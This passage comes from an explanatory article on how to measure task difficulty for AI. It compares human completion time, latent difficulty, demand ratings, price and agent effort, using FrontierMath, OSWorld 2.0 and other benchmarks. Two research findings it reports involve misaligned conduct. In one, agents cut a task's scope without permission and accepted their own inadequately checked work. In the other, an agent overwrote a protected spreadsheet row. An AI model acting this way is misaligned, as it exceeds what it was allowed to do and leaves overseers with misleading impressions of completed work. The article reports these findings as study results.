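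The evidence is not strong, however. Each creativity rating is a guess at how long an expert would take, and an idea that takes a person hours may be familiar to a model from its training. The format may also leave little room for creativity to vary, because every FrontierMath answer must be checkable by a program. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that its author, who helped select problems for contests with numerical answers, found it surprisingly hard to write creative ones in that format. The post describes the AIME as an extreme case. Someone who has seen enough similar problems almost always finds the main idea obvious, and the difficulty lies in calculating correctly within an average of 12 minutes per problem. A commenter added that o3-mini, a model of early 2025, did not always solve problems that needed only a routine use of a fairly standard method.

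Repeated attempts offer another way to separate ideas from execution, since a missing idea should make every attempt fail, while slips should affect only some. In October 2025 Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on FrontierMath's first three tiers. It solved 29% of the problems in a single run and 46% at least once. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, while going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch AI then chose ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved and ran it 100 more times on each, and every run failed.

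This suggests that GPT-5 was missing something on about half the problems, and that slips explain a smaller share of its failures. But 132 failures cannot prove that an idea is missing. A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time would solve it once in 1,024 attempts on average, and would have an 88% chance of failing all 132 attempts. Occasional successes are also ambiguous, because a model may find the right idea only on some runs.

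### A model that thinks more slowly and finishes sooner

Total time can make a model look better at thinking than it is. Holmes and Schmitt give a hypothetical Project Euler problem on which a person thinks for 30 minutes and then spends two hours writing and debugging a program. A model thinks for 45 minutes and writes the program in 15. The model finishes in 60 minutes and the person in 150, but the model takes 50% longer to find the mathematical idea.

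Holmes and Schmitt speculate that this explains their finding that most models' token use grew more slowly than human time as problems got harder. A single problem cannot show how time grows with difficulty, so the table adds an easier one with invented figures.

| | Person thinking | Person coding | Model thinking | Model coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier problem | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
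| Harder problem | 30 minutes | 120 minutes | 45 minutes | 15 minutes |

The person's total time rises fivefold from the easier problem to the harder one, and the model's rises 2.7-fold, so the exponent *b* in Holmes and Schmitt's formula is 0.62, close to the 0.64 they measured for GPT-5.4. But thinking time doubles for the person and rises 2.25-fold for the model, so the exponent for thinking alone is 1.17. The model therefore scales worse than the person at thinking, as Gowers proposed, even though it appears to scale better when total times are compared.

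This works only because coding makes up a larger share of the harder problem. If harder problems mainly needed more thought, the model's fast coding would matter less and the exponent for total time would rise. Holmes and Schmitt therefore expect that a benchmark with more mathematical thinking and less programming might give different results. They also suggest that a model may sometimes avoid the thinking by writing a program that tries many candidate strategies. In that case, fast mechanical work replaces the idea that the person needed 30 minutes to find.

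### Mechanical work that defeats AI

The opposite error occurs when AI fails at actions people find trivial. Such failures may help explain why METR's 2025 time horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. Agents on OSWorld worked from images of a desktop, while agents on WebArena could read the underlying structure of web pages.

METR suggested poor tools as one explanation for the agents' weak results. The OSWorld paper examined 550 failed attempts and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The agents had often planned the right steps in detail and then clicked in the wrong place. METR cautioned that clicking might not explain the poor results on WebArena. The horizons were also rough, because METR assumed the slope and took OSWorld's human times from the lengths of demonstrations.

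In the keystroke-level model, pointing and clicking together take a person 1.3 seconds. Twenty clicks take 26 seconds, which adds almost nothing to the time a person needs for the task. Yet an agent that misses one click in ten and cannot recover from a miss would complete the task only 12% of the time.

Clicking has become a smaller obstacle since then. Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the tasks in a verified version of OSWorld, where the median task takes a person about two minutes. Misplaced clicks still caused some failures in *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), which scored agents on more than 2,800 subgoals within some 300 tasks. Claude Opus 5 reached 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

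*OSWorld 2.0* replaces the short tasks with 108 longer ones, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by reading the company's rules, finding receipts in email, matching them to bank records and responding to a message that arrives halfway through. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The agent must pass all of them to complete a task, but the partial score gives credit for each. In June 2026 the best agent, built on Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. If it had passed each checkpoint independently with a 55% probability, it would have completed a 27-checkpoint task less than once in ten million attempts. The checkpoints it passed were concentrated in tasks that it could do nearly all of.

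Human time predicts full completion fairly well on these tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take people under 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a task that takes longer. If the short tasks typically take half an hour, the odds of success fall by a factor of roughly 1.5 or more each time human time doubles, close to the factor of 1.8 for METR's software tasks. Each time range contains few tasks, so the estimate is uncertain.

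The partial scores show where human time fails as a measure of difficulty for agents. Of the tasks that take a person less than 30 minutes, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. These percentages are consistent with 1/9 and 4/9, so the group may contain as few as nine tasks, but the reasons for failure are clear in individual cases. On a hotel-booking page, an advertisement drifts across the screen. A person closes it easily, but the agent chooses where to click from a screenshot, and the close button has moved by the time it clicks. The researchers conclude that the link between human time and agents' success in software only partly carries over to computer use.

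Agents now complete more of these tasks than in June. The leaderboard site Steel lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 32.0% full completion and an outside test of Opus 5 at 31.4%. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 41.7%, but on a version with changed tasks and grading. Snorkel AI, which ran the outside test, also helped create the benchmark, and companies reported most of the other scores themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a partial score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI simulated these times and used a subset of the tasks. The figures may already be out of date, since IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

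Assuming METR's average slope and that every task has the median length, Opus 5's 31.4% implies a computer-use horizon of about 40 minutes. That is one-eighteenth of the 12-hour software horizon METR estimated for the older Opus 4.6. The gap has probably narrowed since 2025, though the two tests have different standards and the calculation again uses a slope from software tasks.

### Could cognitive time replace total time?

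If typing and clicking add hours without adding difficulty, researchers could plot AI success against cognitive time alone. With a two-hour horizon and METR's average slope, the model from the first example would then have a 66% chance of success on the copying task and 35% on the payment system, instead of 23% on both. It seems right that the copying task comes out easier, but the proposal has several problems.

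People think while they type, so mechanical and cognitive time overlap, and no recording can cleanly separate them. A programmer often discovers a flaw in the design while writing the code. In Holmes and Schmitt's example, the two hours of coding include debugging and finding computational tricks, which are partly cognitive. If half of that time is thinking, the person's thinking time rises from 30 minutes to 90, which is longer than the model's 45. Whether the model thinks more slowly than the person therefore depends on how the researcher divides the coding time.

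A large amount of mechanical work can also cause failures. Holmes and Schmitt describe "context rot", in which a model's own output gradually outweighs the original instructions and its reasoning drifts. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents handled individual clicks and commands well but lost track of the whole task. They dropped stated constraints, missed new messages and forgot precise details they had found earlier. They devoted less than 7% of their effort to recovering from mistakes. On one purchasing task, a chat message changed the budget and the approved suppliers after the agent had started working from older instructions, and it failed to update its plan.

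A person spends almost no time remembering that the budget has changed, so the need to remember adds little to any of the four parts of human time, although it can determine whether an AI succeeds. An agent doing long routine work has more to remember and more chances to forget it, so discarding mechanical time would discard some of the information that predicts failure.

The difficulty of mechanical work also depends on how an agent does it. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, direct file edits and requests to other programs, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these and the graphical interface. Editing a file directly removes most of the clicking, but it creates errors that a person using the interface would be unlikely to make. On the purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. The same half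 hour of human clicking can therefore be almost no work for one agent but risky for another.

A fairer test would keep both kinds of time and let the data determine how much each matters:

log-odds of success = a − β_c · log₂(cognitive time) − β_m · log₂(mechanical time)

Here *a* reflects the model's ability, and the two slopes show how quickly success falls as each kind of time grows. If β_m were zero, cognitive time alone would be enough. If both slopes were well above zero, adding the two times together would lose information. To estimate the slopes, researchers need tasks on which the two times vary separately, such as long copying jobs and short puzzles. FrontierMath's creativity and execution ratings already estimate both times in hours, and every model's results on the same problems could be fitted against them. The fit should also include the background rating.

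## Other ways to measure difficulty

Splitting human time into parts still leaves out much of what makes a task hard for AI, so researchers have tried measures not based on time. An ideal measure would predict which tasks AI will fail before any AI has tried them, mean the same thing in law as in mathematics, and make sense to readers outside the field. Human time is easy to understand, and people can estimate it in advance, but it predicts failure well only in some fields, such as software and Project Euler problems, and barely at all in the MIT FutureTech survey of occupational tasks.

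### Difficulty inferred from AI results

Latent difficulty comes from the record of which models pass which tasks. The two-parameter model, an extension of the Rasch model, gives the probability *p* that a model passes a task:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the task's latent difficulty, and *a* is the task's discrimination, which measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, *p* is 50%. When ability is one unit higher, *p* is 73% if *a* is 1 and 55% if *a* is 0.2. METR's success curve has the same form, but it uses the logarithm of human time in place of *b*, and its slope varies by model instead of by task.

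*BRIDGE* fitted this formula to results on five benchmarks: METR's original 170 tasks, SWE-bench Verified, GDPval, the hacking benchmark Cybench, and MLE-bench, which consists of past machine-learning competitions. The results covered 51% of the possible pairs of model and task. *BRIDGE* then fitted a straight line relating the latent difficulty of METR's tasks to the logarithm of human time. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time, so the line gives an estimated human time for any task that enough models have attempted.

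The line accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. Because METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours, even this close fit leaves a typical error of a factor of three to five. The researchers also checked the line on two benchmarks not used to draw it. On SWE-bench Verified, the inferred times rose with the time ranges that engineers had estimated. On Cybench, 92.3% of the inferred times were between half and twice the time of the first human team to solve the challenge. The sample may be small, since 92.3% matches 12 tasks out of 13, or 24 out of 26. It also excludes every challenge that no model solved, because the formula cannot reliably estimate their times.

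Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did worse at estimating the times directly. They put the Cybench challenges in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. On SWE-bench Verified their estimates were too close together, which would make a success curve look too steep.

Times inferred this way cannot test whether human time predicts AI failure. If models usually fail to transcribe a piece of music that takes a musician half an hour, the formula gives the task a high difficulty, which the line may convert into 20 hours. A plot of AI success against the inferred times would then show AI failing long tasks, whatever the field. The fit on METR's own tasks avoids this problem because METR recorded most of those times separately from the AI results. But that fit and both outside checks come from software and hacking, where earlier studies had already found that human time predicts success.

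The theoretical argument for the straight line has a similar weakness. The researchers reason that ability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon both grow steadily over the years, so the two must rise together. But METR calculates the horizon by assuming that difficulty depends on the logarithm of human time. The researchers also describe their estimate that horizons double about every six months as independent support for METR's trend, although they calibrated it with METR's tasks and times.

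Latent difficulty is still useful for predicting how the next model will do on tasks that earlier models have tried, but it can't be estimated for a new task until several models have attempted it. The scale also depends on which benchmarks are used to build it. *BRIDGE* ranks Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, while Epoch AI, using a similar method on other benchmarks, ranked Gemini 3 Pro first.

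### Human pass rates and ratings

A measure based on people's results avoids this circularity. The simplest is the share of people who get a task right, which would correctly rank the bat-and-ball puzzle as harder than a long sum. When that share is unknown, people can rate how hard a task looks.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared such human judgements with the results of several families of language models. Questions that people found easy were also easier for the models. But the models made mistakes at every level of difficulty, so a person could not safely assume that they would answer an easy question correctly. The models in that study are now several generations old, but the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad suggests that the ordering still holds in contest mathematics, since almost the same problems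 were hard for models and contestants.

Human pass rates are less useful for paid work. Freelancers completed every project in the Remote Labor Index before it entered the benchmark, so the human pass rate is 100% both on projects that AI nearly always fails and on those it finishes in minutes. The rate also depends on who takes the test, since most corporate lawyers can draft a merger agreement but almost nobody in the general population can. METR mentions a further problem with visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Designers deliberately made some of them harder for AI than for people, so human pass rates would make those puzzles look easy.

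### Rating what a task demands

A single rating cannot show whether a task is hard because it needs rare knowledge or careful reasoning, and a model may be strong in one and weak in the other. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each task on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities, such as logical reasoning, picking out relevant information and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the task is to have appeared in textbooks or online, and volume, which is the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need.

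Each scale runs from 0 to 5+, with a written description and three examples for every level. On the natural science scale, level 3 is high-school knowledge, level 4 is undergraduate and level 5+ is graduate. Volume rises one level for each tenfold increase in time, up to 5+ for anything over 1,000 minutes. Keeping volume separate matters for tasks that bundle easy items together. An exercise with ten simple additions, all of which must be right, has a higher volume than a single addition but needs no more skill with numbers.

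GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample and reached a consensus. The rank correlation between their consensus and GPT-4o's ratings ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales.

The levels are also meant to correspond to human pass rates. At level *l*, a random group of 10^l people should have a 95% chance of including at least one who gets the task right. A level 3 task would have a pass rate between about 0.3% and 3%. The examples do not seem to fit this definition. Newton's laws of motion are a level 3 example, but more than 3% of adults can probably state them. It is therefore safer to treat the levels as a ranking than as exact quantities.

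A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, among questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher than that level. This works like a time horizon, but with demand in place of time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

To predict success on new tasks, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models, the most accurate of which was OpenAI's o1. Each predictor learned from its model's results which combinations of ratings lead to failure. The researchers measured a predictor's accuracy as the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a question the model passed than to one it failed. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate models. The 19th rating, unguessability, is the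 chance of getting the question wrong by guessing.

| What the predictor uses | Questions from familiar tasks | Tasks left out of training | Benchmarks left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| All ratings except volume, atypicality and unguessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Only volume, atypicality and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
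| A language model trained on the question text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word statistics from the question text | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| The model's average score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ratings are no more accurate than a trained language model on familiar tasks, but they lose less accuracy on unfamiliar ones. On benchmarks left out of training, their predicted success rates were also more reliable, off by an average of about four percentage points compared with 12 for the language model.

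Human time contributed little to these predictions. The rating for it, volume, was not among the six most useful, and removing it along with atypicality and unguessability lowered accuracy by only one or two hundredths. This is weak evidence about work that takes people days, because the benchmarks consist of text questions and the volume scale distinguishes only tenfold differences in time.

The same measure of accuracy can be estimated for human time on other sets of tasks, using the slope of the success curve and the spread of task lengths. On METR's original software tasks, human time would score about 0.9 for a model whose horizon is near the middle of the range of task lengths. In the MIT FutureTech survey it would score about 0.55, barely better than guessing. The 0.75 for demand ratings comes from different tasks, so it cannot be compared directly with these figures. Still, the figures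 suggest that demand ratings could add the most in occupational work, where nobody seems to have tried them in this way.

The ratings worked least well for strong reasoning models. For o1, on benchmarks left out of training, the ratings scored 0.71 and the trained language model 0.70. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions. The models of 2026 are far stronger than o1, so the scales would need many more questions at the top, and a finer division of level 5+, to be informative about them.

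Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which summarizes the version of the study published in *Nature*, reports that the method predicts results on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. In the preprint, the method's score for predicting GPT-4o's results is 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.83 on benchmarks left out of training. If the 88% is the same quantity as the 0.88, it is not the share of predictions that were correct.

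### Price

Price is easy to understand and to find out in advance. It also reflects more than time, since clients pay more per hour for rare skills. SWE-Lancer allows a direct test of price as a measure of difficulty because its tasks had real prices. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes it as more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, worth over $1 million in total and up to $32,000 each.

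METR found no significant link between the price of a SWE-Lancer job and whether o1 could do it. This surprised METR because SWE-Lancer seems to test much the same skills as HCAST and SWE-bench Verified, where human time does predict success. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's earnings also show no sign that it failed mostly on expensive jobs. It passed 26.2% of the programming jobs and 44.9% of the tasks that involved picking the best technical proposal, and it earned $403,000, about 40% of the money. If it had failed mostly on expensive jobs, its share of the money would probably have been lower than its pass rates, but it was between them. This comparison depends on how the money was divided between the two kinds of task.

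Price is unlikely to measure difficulty for AI better than completion time does on the Remote Labor Index, because prices there closely follow the hours that freelancers reported, and AI success did not fall as the hours rose. Prices also reflect wage differences between fields, so a lawyer's two-hour memo may cost as much as a transcriber's week of work without being any harder for AI.

### Dependent steps

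If errors accumulate along a chain of steps, the number of dependent steps should predict failure better than the time a person takes to complete them. Counting steps works when researchers design the chain themselves, as with the running totals that Sinha and colleagues used. The number of steps also helps explain METR's weak results on video, where longer footage adds few steps.

Outside designed tasks, steps are hard to count before anyone has done the work. The number also depends on the route, since one agent may edit a spreadsheet with a single command while another clicks through 50 cells. *BRIDGE* cites a partial solution called TaskSense, a 2025 method for computer tasks. It divides a task into the mental steps that come before each action, scores the difficulty of each step and adds up the scores. The totals correlate strongly with the time people take. This could reduce the need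 to time people, but a score that closely follows human time will probably miss the same aspects of difficulty that human time misses.

A step count also doesn't show how risky each step is, and one very risky step can matter more than dozens of safe ones. To be useful, the count would therefore need to come with a rating of the hardest step, which is close to what the demand scales provide.

### The agent's own effort

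Researchers can measure an agent's effort by its running time, number of steps or token use, without involving people. If agents worked longer on harder tasks, as people tend to, effort could indicate difficulty. On Project Euler, failed attempts typically used far more tokens than successful ones.

Research tasks showed no such pattern. The nine agents in *Into the Unknown* had no time limit, and none of their 135 papers met all the requirements that scientists had set. Among pairs of papers by the same agent, the share in which the longer run scored higher minus the share in which it scored lower was −0.06 (95% interval −0.26 to 0.14), so an agent's running time gave almost no information about which of its papers would be weak.

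The running times partly reflect agents' poor decisions about when to stop. The researchers read 64 of the runs and found that in 58 the agent had accepted its own work after too little checking. In 21 it had reduced the scope of the task without permission. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished may run for only a short time on a very hard problem.

Effort is even less useful for comparing agents. When different agents worked on the same problem, the longer run scored lower in about two thirds of pairs, excluding ties. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran for a median of 19.5 hours and met 52% of the scientists' criteria for the research itself, while GPT-5.6 Sol ran for 2.9 hours and met 75%. Step counts aren't comparable either, because each agent program counts steps differently. Kimi K3 had a median of 4,409 steps and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 261. Effort can also be measured only after an agent has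 tried the task, so at best it can flag finished work that deserves a closer check.

### Reporting success rates by domain

None of these measures meets all four requirements.

| Measure | Predicts AI failure on new tasks? | Available before an AI tries? | Comparable across domains? | Clear to a reader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | Well in software and on Project Euler, barely in occupational tasks | Yes | As an amount of work, but not as difficulty | Yes |
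| Latent difficulty | No, because it needs results on the task itself | No | Only if one general ability explains success everywhere | Only after conversion to another unit |
| Demand ratings | Moderately, on text questions | Yes | Yes, by design | Partly, because there are 19 numbers |
| Human pass rates and ratings | Roughly, in contests and short questions | Yes | Only if similar people take every test | Yes |
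| Price | Not on SWE-Lancer | Yes | Only where wages are similar | Yes |
| Dependent steps | In designed chains | Rarely | No, because people count steps differently | Partly |
| Agent's effort | Not on research tasks | No | No | Partly |
| Success rate by domain | On average, but not for single tasks | Yes, once AI has tried similar tasks | No | Yes |

The simplest option, in the last row, is the success rate. METR suggests that it may be more informative than a horizon where human time predicts failure poorly. Calculating it doesn't require assuming a slope, and small errors in it stay small. Employers can also use it to estimate what share of their tasks AI can do. If a benchmark fairly samples the tasks in an accounts department, a 60% success rate means that AI can do about 60% of them.

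A success rate depends on the mix of tasks. Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of one set of questions correctly, and Zhou and colleagues point out that adding many copies of the hardest ones would push its score below 40% without any change in the model. Rates for different benchmarks are therefore not comparable, and a rising rate may mean only that the tasks got easier. Researchers can limit this problem by keeping the tasks fixed and reporting each kind of work separately, with its human times and the standard for success, but an overall rate still cannot show which tasks AI will fail.

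Human completion time can be useful alongside a success rate even if it doesn't predict failure, because it measures how much work a task contains. Suppose a department has 40 one-hour tasks and 10 eight-hour tasks, and an AI completes 24 of the short ones and two of the long ones. That is 52% of the tasks but only 33% of the 120 hours of work. If success were unrelated to length, the two percentages would be about the same, so comparing them is also a quick way to check whether the AI fails long tasks more often.

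For tasks that AI has not yet tried, another measure can supply the probability of success while human time supplies the size of the task:

expected hours of work completed = p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + …

Here *t* is each task's human time, and *p* is its chance of success, predicted from demand ratings or from results on similar tasks. If past results suggest a 90% chance of success on the eight-hour copying job and 20% on the eight-hour search for a fault in a payment system, the expected amount is 8.8 of the 16 hours. A model with a two-hour horizon and METR's average slope would have a 23% chance on each task, which gives an expected 3.7 hours.

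AI saves fewer hours of human work than it completes. If a person needs an hour to check each result, the net gain in the example falls from 8.8 hours to 6.8, and it falls further if the checker misses an error.
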